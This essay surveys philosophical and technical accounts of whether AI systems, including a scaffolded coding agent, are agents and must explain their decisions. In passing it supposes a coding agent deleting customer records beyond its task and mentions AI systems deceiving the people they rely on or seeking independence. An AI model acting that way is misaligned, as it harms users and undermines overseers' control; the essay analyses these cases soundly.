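# How to decide whether an AI system is an agent, and whether it must be able to explain its decisions

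## What the question asks, and why randomness does not settle it

In computing, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In philosophy, an agent is something that can act intentionally. People now use the word in both senses when they discuss artificial intelligence (AI). Software companies sell "AI agents" that write code and handle customers' complaints, and engineers, lawyers and philosophers have reason to ask whether such a system really acts or merely produces outputs, and whether it must be able to explain its decisions to count as an agent.

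Most of the argument concerns large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some writers hold that such a model is only a stochastic process, meaning a sequence of random variables. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes the language model as an "engine of stochastic inference". Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, adds that an agent that can bear moral responsibility must take its actions as its own and be able to justify or repudiate them, and that language models do neither. Together, these claims amount to the position that a language model is not an agent because its outputs are random and it cannot explain why it produced them. These are separate objections, and the one about randomness is easier to answer.

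### Two meanings of "agent"

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a computing definition of an agent and a philosophical one. The computing definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. The philosophical definition makes agency the capacity to act intentionally, where the intention stems from some reason for the action. The textbook definition is very easy to meet. A motion-sensitive light switch meets it, and *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) mentions such a switch as something nobody credits with much agency. How hard the philosophical definition is to meet depends on what an intention is, which philosophers disagree about.

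Even within computing, the word "agent" has lost precision. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, recalls that two researchers warned in 1995 that it might become a "noise term". Bent finds two papers at one conference that both centre on the word, but one applies it to a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions and the other to learning programs that play hide and seek. Bent proposes that an agent must, at minimum, have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue its goals through several planned steps, and keep a representation of the environment that persists between interactions. A basic chatbot does not meet these requirements. On a natural reading, a thermostat doesn't either, though it counts as an agent under the textbook definition. Bent deliberately avoids the philosophical question. Someone who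 calls a product an agent may therefore be making a claim about how it is built or about its intentions, and good evidence about how it is built does not settle whether it has intentions.

### Three systems to judge

Three examples will serve as test cases throughout.

The thermostat hangs on a bedroom wall and is set to 20 degrees. It switches the heating on when its sensor reads below 19.5 and off when it reads above 20.5. It does not learn or keep a record.

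In a single prompt, a user gives the language model a function that computes invoice totals and asks why discounted orders come out wrong. The model replies once, attributing the error to a line that applies the discount twice. It has no tools, so it cannot run the code, and it retains nothing afterwards.

The coding agent uses the same model inside a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools and memory. The user tells it to fix the invoice bug without breaking anything else, then goes home. For several hours the system searches the code, edits files, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again. It writes notes to a memory file and reads them back later. It then proposes a change for a person to review.

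Bent quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who says that a model prompted once is clearly not an agent, while a system that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is. By this distinction, one of the two software examples is an agent and the other is not, although both use the same model with identical parameters.

### Every agent is a stochastic process

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, write agents down as probability distributions from the start. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent as a function

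$$\lambda : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of possible histories of actions and observations that end in an observation, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available actions, and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ is the set of probability distributions over those actions. For each history, in other words, the function gives the probability of each action. Such a rule is also what the field calls a policy, and *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) declines to draw any real distinction between an agent and a policy. The environment gets a matching definition, a function from histories to distributions over observations. Let the two take turns and they generate a sequence $A_1O_1, A_2O_2, \dots$, which is a stochastic process by definition. Nor does the formalism require real chance. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines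 deterministic agents alongside stochastic ones, and a deterministic agent is simply the case in which one action has probability 1.

Anything that acts in a world can be described as a stochastic process, including a human chess player. Describing a language model this way therefore doesn't rule out that it is an agent, much as saying that a whale has mass doesn't rule out that it is a mammal.

The formalism does not show that anything is an agent in the philosophical sense, either. Abel and colleagues point out that their definitions are symmetric, so swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. They speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its observations can influence what it does (plasticity) and its actions can influence what it observes (empowerment). But they also prove that the agent's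 plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa, so whenever the thermostat passes their test, the house passes too. The result is a good account of how information flows between the two, but a poor guide to which one is trying to keep the bedroom warm.

Chai and Railton compare a robot vacuum cleaner with a particle of dust that draughts blow around the room. The two may trace similar paths, but only the vacuum's path is best explained as the pursuit of a task. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, distinguishes more generally between explaining a system intentionally, by the options it had and the goals and beliefs that led it to one of them, and explaining it mechanically or stochastically, as physicists explain the diffusion of heat. Human behaviour can be explained both ways, and the neural explanation does not make the intentional one false. List's test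 is whether the intentional explanation does better. For a thermostat it does not, because a rule about temperatures explains everything and talk of what the device "believes" adds nothing. List reaches the same verdict on a simple chess computer. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation in which both agents and mere devices output probabilities.

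### How a language model samples, and what the scaffold adds

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) explains that the model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution over the next token, and that the chatbot around it must still choose one. The chatbot then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again.

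Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the choice with numbers. The model gives each token $i$ in its vocabulary a raw score $z_i$. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. In their example, a customer-support system has four candidates, each treated as a single token, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

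| Candidate | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

To sample, the software lays these probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a random number. Suppose it draws 0.70. At temperature 1, looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637 and escalation covers 0.637 to 0.839, so the system escalates. At temperature 0.5, the lookup covers 0 to 0.869, so the same draw produces a lookup.

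Operators can also turn off the random draw. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and software usually does this when the temperature is set to zero. Even with sampling on, the "random" numbers normally come from an algorithm that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model given the same seed, text and numerical conditions produce identical output.

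Commercial services can still give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to server load. Whether a system counts as an agent should not depend on that load. The server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so rounding makes the sums differ slightly. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text changes with it. In the company's test, reported in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, 1,000 identical requests to a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens.

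The scaffold turns this text into actions. In Hydari and Iqbal's description, each round begins when the software assembles a context from the goal, the conversation so far, the memory and the available tools. The model generates text; the software parses the text as an action, such as running the tests; a tool carries the action out and returns a result; the software updates its stored state and starts the next round. From this one can write down the policy of the whole coding agent. If $c(h)$ is the context that the scaffold builds from history $h$, the probability of action $a$ is the total probability of all the texts $y$ that the software would parse as $a$:

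$$\pi(a \mid h) = \sum_{y\,:\,\mathrm{Parse}(y)=a} \; \prod_n p(y_n \mid c(h), y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

A change to the memory file can therefore change the policy even if the model stays the same. It also follows that a change in wording may or may not change what the system does. A hundred phrasings can all parse as "run the tests", while one extra word in a database query can select different customers.

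Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, locates agency in this persistent loop and summarizes the idea as "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". The formula for $\pi$ does not show whether the coding agent pursues a goal, because a scaffold could also loop a model that opens files aimlessly.

### What survives of the argument from randomness

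Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that AI systems are tools, not agents, even when their behaviour is partly random. For Rehak, agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an outcome that could have been different, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. AI systems, on this account, get their aims from outside and behave deterministically unless developers deliberately build in random parameters, as with ChatGPT. In both cases, the behaviour results from design decisions.

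Rehak is right to correct anyone who takes ChatGPT's varied answers as a sign of independence, and Keshet agrees that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". But it does not follow that a system cannot be an agent because it contains a random draw, or because it is deterministic. Sampling neither excludes nor confers agency, because it is not believable that an operator could remove an obstacle to agency by setting the temperature to zero, or add agency by raising it.

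List explains why determinism does not rule out choice. The full physical state of a computer may fix its next step, while a coarser description, in terms of what the system represents and aims at, leaves several actions possible. List holds that the possibilities at this coarser level are the ones that matter for choice. A choice can also be predictable. List's friends know that List will order a non-alcoholic drink, but List still chooses it. Keshet reaches the opposite verdict on language models but also holds that free will does not depend on indeterminism. Keshet argues that nothing in the model means anything to the model itself and that the model does not own its outputs as commitments. These objections would apply equally at temperature zero, where there is no random sampling, so the sceptic's best argument does not depend on randomness.

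Randomness can even be useful to an agent. A rock-paper-scissors player who never randomises will lose to anyone who spots the pattern. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that systems acting as agents often need to sample from a particular distribution, and they find that language models do this badly. Strong models could convert a supplied random seed into the desired distribution, but sampled poorly without one. On this evidence, language models fall short as agents partly because they are not random enough when a task requires it.

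Rehak's point about aims does not depend on probability, so it needs its own answer. Chai and Railton accept that people mostly set the end goals of present AI agents, whose freedom lies in forming sub-goals and carrying out plans, but they do not conclude that agency is absent. A passenger names the destination and the driverless car works out how to get there, much as a human taxi driver would. Whether a system pursues a goal is a separate question from where the goal came from. The comparison has a limit, since the taxi driver has other aims and can refuse the fare. Someone who thinks an agent must choose its own final ends will side with Rehak here, whatever the facts about sampling.

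### Opacity, and four meanings of "explaining a decision"

The complaint about explanation often starts from opacity, which means that people can record the computation behind an output but cannot understand it in terms they can use. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes systems that in effect train themselves, so that typically even their designers cannot understand how they operate. Opacity is different from randomness, because an engineer can fix the seed, replay the language model's reply exactly and save every number along the way, and still not know why the model identified that line of the invoice function as the problem. The thermostat is hardly opaque, but human brains are very opaque, and List notes that people explain one another's conduct well enough without looking at neurons.

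The demand that a system "explain its decision" can then mean any of four things:

1. An explanation exists. There is some true account of why the system did this rather than that, whether or not anybody knows it.
2. The system can state an explanation when someone asks for one.
3. The system's statement is true: it names what in fact produced the decision.
4. Other people can reconstruct what led to the decision, from records and without relying on the system's word.

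In the three examples, whether an explanation exists, whether someone can reconstruct it and whether the system can state it are separate questions. The thermostat's switching has an explanation, which an engineer can reconstruct from a log of temperatures, but the thermostat states nothing. The language model will readily state why it blamed that line, but its statement is also sampled text and may sound just as plausible whether or not it matches the computation that produced the first reply. For the coding agent, a reviewer can use a log. Hydari and Iqbal recommend that operators record each context, model output, parsed action, tool result, retry and change of state, because the final answer alone often hides where two runs diverged. Such a log lets a reviewer see that the system edited the tax module after a particular test failed, but not why the model scored that edit above another.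 The reviewer can therefore reconstruct the sequence of steps and still be unable to explain an individual step.

According to the slogan, a system that cannot say why it acted is not an agent. Taken literally, this requires only that an agent be able to state a reason, true or not, which language models do easily and dogs never do. A sceptic who wants the slogan to exclude language models has to require a true statement or, as Keshet does, one that the system can stand behind as its own.

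## Choosing an account of agency that fits the purpose

Whether an agent has to give true reasons for what it does depends partly on what people need the word "agent" for. Suppose the coding agent deletes a table of customer records while fixing the invoice bug. The engineer who has to stop this happening again wants to predict what the system will do. The customers want to know whom to hold responsible. A philosopher might ask whether the system has moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake, so permanently switching it off would need a justification. A regulator might ask whether software like this should have access to customer records at all. No single account of agency is likely to serve all four purposes.

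Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium where two speakers gave similar advice. Dominic Martin, who works on business ethics, recommended that debates about AI start from the practical question at stake, such as responsibility or governance, and leave aside whether the systems are conscious. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher who works on moral status, advised people to ask which capacities matter for the question at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

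This is good advice, but it can be abused. A company could call its product an agent in advertisements and a tool in court. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing the purpose and the account of agency before they look at the system, and by keeping to both even if they dislike the conclusion.

Some accounts are too broad for any of these purposes. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders count anything that initiates a change in its environment as an agent, and they accept that this includes both people and earthquakes. Van Lier objects in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that "agent" would then mean little more than "cause". The accounts below are all narrow enough to exclude earthquakes.

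### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance requires the least of a system. One treats the system as rational, works out what it should believe given its situation and what it should want given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. If the predictions are good, it is an intentional system, and nobody has to find anything inside it that looks like a belief. *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (Popa, 2021) quotes Dennett's remark that such a system is intentional "whatever its innards".

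Taking the intentional stance is a way of seeing objective patterns in a system's behaviour, as Dung explains in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, so its goals are not a matter of taste. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's argument for people who work on AI safety, concludes that they should debate how much sense it makes to consider a given system an agent, with the information they have, instead of whether future systems will "be agents".

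The stance works well for the coding agent. Suppose its first edit corrects the invoices but makes a tax test fail. If we assume that the agent wants to fix the bug without breaking anything else, we can predict that it will revise the edit, even if we know nothing about token probabilities. The single prompt provides less evidence, because the model acts only once and we can't see whether it would keep pursuing a goal.

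It is also unclear which goal to attribute to the model. Dung suggests that people can best predict large language models by attributing to them the goal of accurate text prediction, whereas the user would probably say that the model is trying to help. These two goals can lead to different predictions when the user's code is full of beginners' mistakes, because the most likely continuation of bad code may be more bad code, while a helpful reply would correct it. Dennett was willing to attribute a few simple beliefs to devices like the thermostat, but List's verdict on them still holds.

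The engineer could settle for this stance. Its main drawback is that its predictions are only as good as the guess about the system's goal. People guess well about one another and about chess programs because they already know roughly what the goals are, but the goal of a new kind of system may be uncertain. The stance is also of little help to the customers, since people can easily predict that a chess program will try to capture the queen without blaming it for doing so.

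### The standard theory: belief and desire as causes

Philosophers of action mostly start from the work of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On the current standard theory, an event is an action only if someone does it intentionally and for a reason, and the reason consists of a desire and a belief that cause the event in the right way. In Popa's example, a desire for coffee and a belief that there is some in the cupboard make sense of a trip to the cupboard and cause it.

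The words "in the right way" exclude cases like one of Davidson's, in which a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope and believes that letting go would do it. This thought unnerves the climber so much that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's desire and belief caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. Davidson at first held that an intention consisted only of suitable desires and beliefs, but later treated it as a separate state (Longin, 2020, *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*).

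This is a sensible place to start when assigning blame, since blame depends heavily on what someone meant to do. The thermostat does not qualify, because a reading of 19 degrees makes it switch on the heating without combining with any desire. Whether the two software examples qualify depends on whether a language model can have the kind of beliefs and desires Davidson had in mind. Longin thinks that no current system does, because its states represent things only through the meaning given to them by the developers who built it or the people who interpret it, and reasons supplied from outside do not cause actions the way one's own reasons do.

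However, Longin does not conclude that the standard theory is right for AI. Much of what adults do is automatic, and young children seem to act before they have the mental states the theory requires. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, similarly complains that philosophers who model agency on human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of its simpler forms. *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* mentions that some philosophers hold a stricter version, in which an agent must be able to justify its actions rationally.

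### The objection that language models believe and want nothing

Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, told the symposium that language models are not agents in any meaningful sense. On this view, they are statistical systems that reproduce patterns in text that people wrote, and they have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Their agent-like behaviour is not evidence of the mental states that produce such behaviour in people. Hattiangadi does not expect greater intelligence to make them agents, and worries more that people will trust them as though they already were.

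Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue the case in detail for one kind of mental state, the intention to communicate. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", what she has said depends on whether she means the animal or the sports equipment. A speaker need not have this intention consciously. It is enough that an inner state represents the animal and explains why she says the words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even this:

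- The software that prepares text for the model cuts it into tokens for efficiency, not meaning, and gives "bat" the same number whichever sort of bat is in question.
- The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in the numbers it receives indicates that they stand for language.
- Training teaches the model to predict tokens. If it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens go together, and if it has any intention, it is to predict the missing one.
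- When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she recalls a subway line and says what she believes. The model has no memory of the subway and only calculates what text is likely to follow.

The point about tokens is the weakest. The calculation only starts with the number for "bat". The network then combines each token's representation with those of the surrounding words, so "bat" has a different internal representation in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. The point about proteins seems to exclude too much, because a nerve impulse in a human brain also carries no label showing whether it came from the eye or the ear. Besides training models to predict text, developers now use reinforcement learning, which can reward a coding model when its code passes the tests. It is therefore at least unclear that a system trained this way could "intend" only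 to predict tokens.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider a reply from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, who hold that words keep their meaning through their history of use. Someone who has read only one false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to Peano, so perhaps a language model can too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Saul Kripke's point that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't intend this, so they aren't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they see no clear argument either way about whether models can have even this slight intention.

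Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, their argument does not establish Hattiangadi's broader claim at the symposium. A dog can want its dinner without having intentions about what English words mean. Similarly, even if the coding agent's sentences were, strictly speaking, meaningless, other states of the system might have represented the invoice code and guided its edits.

Several philosophers think that such states would be enough for belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet key conditions of the leading theories of what makes an inner state represent something. They treat as a further question whether the models also have the dispositions to act that a mind with desires and intentions would need. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues more modestly that people's ordinary practice of attributing beliefs and desires gives some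 reason to accept them in language models, so long as beliefs and desires are understood in an undemanding way. Later evidence could defeat that reason. Consciousness calls for more caution. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) deliberately adopts the theory most favourable to the models and still finds only a limited range of mental states.

Dung uses a test for belief that Newen and Starzak devised for animals. The system must have states that carry information, are separate from its motivations, and can combine with different motivations. These states must have some structure, such as parts that stand for objects and properties, and the system must revise them when new evidence arrives. A thermostat's reading fails the test because it can only switch the heating. The coding agent has a better claim to having beliefs. Suppose it learns from an error message that the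 tax module reads the same discount field as the invoice function. It can use this fact to fix the bug, and it could have used the same fact to write documentation if the user had asked for that instead.

Hattiangadi is right that resemblance proves little when a system has learned from human text. People write things like "I want to get this right", so a model will too. But the coding agent also changes files, and changes its approach when the results are bad, which is better evidence than anything it writes about itself. Researchers disagree about whether examining a model's internals would help. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the present methods are too fragile for questions about belief and desire. On the evidence so far, the coding agent plausibly has beliefs in an undemanding sense. Its desires are more doubtful,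 since it would pursue the opposite task just as diligently if the user assigned it.

### Barandiaran's objection: nothing matters to the system

Another argument against counting AI systems as agents doesn't depend on beliefs. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for agency.

The first is individuality, which means an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because it makes and maintains its own boundary.

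The second condition, interactional asymmetry, is that the agent must be the source of its activity and not just be moved by outside forces. Barandiaran and colleagues find this surprisingly hard to define. An agent need not supply most of the energy for what it does. For example, the wind carries a gliding bird, which steers by small movements of its wings. A cause somewhere inside the body is also not enough, because the system as a whole has to drive what it does.

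The remaining condition is normativity, which means that an agent regulates its activity according to norms, so things can go well or badly for it. Barandiaran and colleagues combine the conditions by defining an agent as a self-maintaining organization that adjusts its dealings with its environment in ways that help keep it going. Even a very simple precursor of a cell can meet this definition, and in principle something that is not alive could too.

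None of the three examples meets these conditions. The thermostat keeps the bedroom at 20 degrees, which matters to the sleeper, but the thermostat would last just as long in a freezing room. *Transforming Agency* (2024) applies the conditions to ChatGPT and concludes that it fails, because it does not sustain itself, its standards of success come from the people who trained it, and it mostly reacts. The paper accepts that adding the kind of software that turns a model into a coding agent increases the asymmetry, since the system then changes the circumstances it later responds to, but the other two conditions remain unmet. At the symposium, Barandiaran described current AI as intelligence without agency.

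Longin replies that AI systems meet all three conditions. Their programming lets them distinguish themselves from their environment, they use computing resources to act on it, and they trivially have norms because developers program them to minimize errors or maximize rewards. This reply is too quick, because Longin's own summary of the theory requires the norms to come from the system itself, and an error measure written by a developer doesn't come from the system.

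Dung's general approach gives a better reply. Dung argues that an account of agency should not rule out a system because of its origin or material, since that would implausibly deny agency to an AI that behaved and functioned exactly like a human. Barandiaran and colleagues require no particular material, but they do require self-maintenance, and it is not obvious why mattering should depend on that. A hunger striker, for example, is clearly an agent despite acting against the body's survival. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) could accommodate this case, because it traces agency upwards from self-sustaining proto-cells through bodily skills to human autonomy. The striker might be maintaining a way of life, or an identity, at the body's expense. But if an agent can maintain an identity instead of a body, it is harder to explain why a sufficiently persistent artificial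 system could never have one.

The engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a system to which nothing matters can still delete the records, and will do so in predictable circumstances. The dispute is relevant to moral status, because it is hard to see how anyone could wrong the coding agent if nothing can go well or badly for it.

### Popa's objection: the goals belong to people

Popa's objection is milder. Popa accepts that some AI systems have a minimal kind of agency, because they behave as though they are pursuing a goal and can find their own ways of reaching it. But Popa denies that this agency could make a system morally responsible. Popa's account uses the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, but lets people supply the norm.

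Popa distinguishes two meanings of "autonomous". A machine may operate without intervention, or it may pursue goals under changing conditions. Popa grants that AI can do both and can set itself sub-goals, but these serve goals that come from a research programme or a design. Popa's example is software that monitors people's mental health and, when the information is ambiguous, overestimates the risk that a user will self-harm. This makes sense only given the goal that people in distress should seek help, which the designers chose. In an animal, survival and reproduction can be such goals without anyone having chosen them.

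Popa uses this to deal with what Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap, the worry that when a machine learns for itself, nobody has enough control over it to take the blame. Popa recommends asking what the machine was for and which other values it should have respected. A toy robot that learns to race round the flat and injures a child has served its goal of entertaining the child but broken a safety norm, which its makers should have built in and tested. The same questions apply to the coding agent, which the user told to fix a bug "without breaking anything else". If it deleted customer records, then even without understanding every calculation in the model, we can ask whether the user, the developers of the model or the builders of the scaffold should have made sure it respected that condition.

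Noller, in *Extended human agency*, reaches a similar position by treating AI as an extension of human agency. Van Lier says that a prompted language model acts only as part of a collaborative agent, whose other part is the user who writes the prompt and judges the reply. This account fits the single prompt well, where the user has to decide whether the model's diagnosis is right and make the correction. It fits the coding agent less well while the user is asleep.

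Sebo warns against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, and human goals also come from biology, upbringing and other influences that people did not choose. If an outside origin were enough to make a goal someone else's, nobody would have goals of their own. A taxi driver gets the destination from the passenger but is still responsible for dangerous driving.

Popa could fairly answer that the driver can refuse the fare, but this changes the objection. It is now about whether the system can examine a goal and give it up for a reason, rather than where the goal came from. Chai and Railton, whose account of agency comes below, say that natural agents revise their end goals as well as their plans. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent must do so. Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, discusses Wolfhart Totschnig's view that a fully autonomous agent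 will be able to change its goals in the light of its values, and disputes that keeping the same goal rules out full autonomy.

If the objection from borrowed goals is restated in terms of revision, it gives a reason not to blame the coding agent as one would blame the driver. The same reason would apply to a small child, which seems right, because people do not blame small children in that way either.

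### Profiles and levels

The accounts so far mostly return a yes or a no. Other writers think that agency has several dimensions and that a system can have a lot of one and little of another. Dung proposes five:

1. Goal-directedness. At the minimum, there are states that a system aims for in many situations and maintains against disturbance, and attributing these goals helps people to predict or understand it. At a high level, the system has goal-directed control, which means that it chooses actions by representing their outcomes and the value of those outcomes. A creature of habit has merely learned which actions pay.
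2. Autonomy. A system has some if it starts acting without anyone prompting it, and more if it relies on what it has learned and not on what its designers built in.
3. Efficacy. The system changes the world without a human having to carry out the change. It counts as low if the environment is only virtual or if a person supervises.
4. Planning. The system has learned that an outcome can be worth having for what it leads to later, and can pursue such chains over a long time.
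5. Intentionality. The system acts for reasons. Dung thinks it sufficient that it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorsing some and rejecting others.

Patrick Butlin argues that some reinforcement-learning systems already act for reasons, because they represent which states their actions lead to and how valuable those states are, and choose accordingly. Dung counts this as goal-directed control and reserves intentionality for systems whose reasons are their own in a fuller sense.

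Dung says that language models without added tools lack autonomy and efficacy. The other entries in this table follow from applying Dung's definitions to the three examples.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Language model, one prompt | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Borderline | Minimal | Minimal, perhaps high |
| Autonomy | Runs unprompted, learns nothing | None | Works for hours after one instruction |
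| Efficacy | Heats a real room by itself | None | Low: edits files, and a person reviews the result |
| Planning | None | Little | Many steps over several hours |
| Intentionality | None | In dispute | In dispute |

In the table, the thermostat rates higher than the language model on autonomy and efficacy but lower on planning. On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another only if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one, so these two can't be ranked by overall agency. This is a reasonable result because they do different things, such as diagnosing a bug and heating a house.

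One difficulty with Dung's graded account is that it still depends on a yes-or-no question about whether a system has minimal goal-directedness. Dung holds that a system without it scores nothing on the other dimensions either, so a robot that moves about at random is not an agent, however independent it looks. A thermostat maintains a temperature despite open windows and cold nights, which is exactly the behaviour Dung tells researchers to look for. But attributing a goal to the thermostat doesn't help us predict anything that its simple rule doesn't, and usefulness is supposed to justify the attribution. Depending on which of these considerations one emphasizes, the thermostat either has a modest profile or is not an agent at all.

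Chai and Railton, in a working paper updated in July 2026, list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation (assigning expected values to possible actions), decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning from the difference between what the system expected and what happened, and autonomy in exercising the rest. They mainly add to a list like Dung's the idea that the capacities work together. An agent acts on its expectations, finds out when they were wrong and does better next time. A sponge larva does a little of this when it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place to settle on the reef, though it cannot plan.

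By this standard the thermostat ranks near the bottom, because it has a fixed set of responses and does not learn. Chai and Railton say that early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts, and the single reply about invoices is also just a reaction to a prompt. They count coding agents among the commercially mature kinds of AI agent. The coding example here fits their cycle closely, because each test compares the expected result of an edit with the actual result.

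Sebo prefers levels to dimensions. Minimal agency consists of goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which Sebo associates mostly with adult humans, adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. The thermostat interacts with its environment but does not adapt, so it probably falls short of the minimal level, and a single reply to a prompt is little evidence of reaching it. The coding agent reaches the minimal level, but the dispute with Hattiangadi also applies to whether it reaches the intentional level. The agent can criticize its own plan, and a model can decline a request, but neither ability shows that the system can revise its desires for reasons, as rational agency requires.

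### Who requires consciousness

Few of these accounts explicitly require consciousness. Dennett's stance does not, and none of Dung's dimensions presupposes it. Dung excludes consciousness for two reasons. It is notoriously hard to investigate, so an account that relied on it would make agency equally hard to establish. A concept of agency that is independent of consciousness can also explain differences between animals, or between AI systems, that consciousness does not. Dung leaves open whether some forms of agency in fact require conscious experience, even though the definitions do not.

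The standard theory is less clear about whether agency requires consciousness. It is based on beliefs and desires, and people have many that they are not thinking about. But philosophers in that tradition often expect an agent to be able to call its reasons consciously to mind. Rehak, as the previous section mentioned, requires a moment of conscious decision. At the symposium, Patricia Gautrin, who studies AI ethics, said that if moral agency requires experience, even a very sophisticated AI might not be a moral agent, because it could be like the philosopher's "zombie", which behaves exactly as a person does but feels nothing. Gautrin prefers the view that what counts is a system's ability to weigh alternatives and decide in morally relevant situations. Tegan Maharaj, who works on AI safety, said that governance and safety do not depend on consciousness, which is surely right in the case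 of the deleted records.

Dung reports that, on the dominant view, moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences, though some philosophers think a kind of agency without consciousness might be enough. Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think AI agents have experiences, and add that very little is understood about what experience is or what it contributes to thought. Someone who accepts the dominant view could show that the coding agent has every one of Dung's dimensions of agency and still not know whether it matters morally.

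### What a profile settles, and where a threshold has to come from

A profile shows people what to change. Knowing only that the coding agent "is an agent" doesn't help the engineer protect the customer records. If the engineer learns that it plans over several hours and can write to the database unsupervised, they can limit either one. Removing its access lowers its efficacy without affecting its ability to find bugs. Profiles can also explain harms that a yes-or-no answer would hide. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook argues that modern systems are neither ordinary tools nor full agents. They lack the surface features people use to recognize an agent, yet they can process information well enough to undermine people's goals. A user may therefore not be on guard when a system is working against them.

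Dung uses the dimensions similarly when discussing whether AI might seek power at humanity's expense. Low autonomy and efficacy reduce the danger, because people can stop prompting the system or stop carrying out its suggestions. Some danger remains, since a system might deceive the people it relies on or find ways to become more independent.

But lawmakers have to decide which systems a law covers, and a profile doesn't give them a cutoff. Sebo's levels seem more helpful because they have boundaries, but one still has to decide which boundary matters for which purpose, and whether a system that meets half the conditions has crossed it. Dung acknowledges this problem in the case of moral status. On Dung's account, minimal goal-directedness is necessary but not sufficient for a system to have moral status because of its agency. Reflective endorsement of one's own interests might be sufficient,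 but Dung does not commit to that.

Lawmakers face this problem with other things that come in degrees. Alcohol impairs drivers gradually, but the law still sets a limit that reflects how many accidents people will tolerate. A regulator could similarly require human approval before any AI system that plans over many steps deletes records it cannot restore. This rule would cover the coding agent but not the thermostat or the single reply, and the regulator could apply it without deciding whether Hattiangadi is right.

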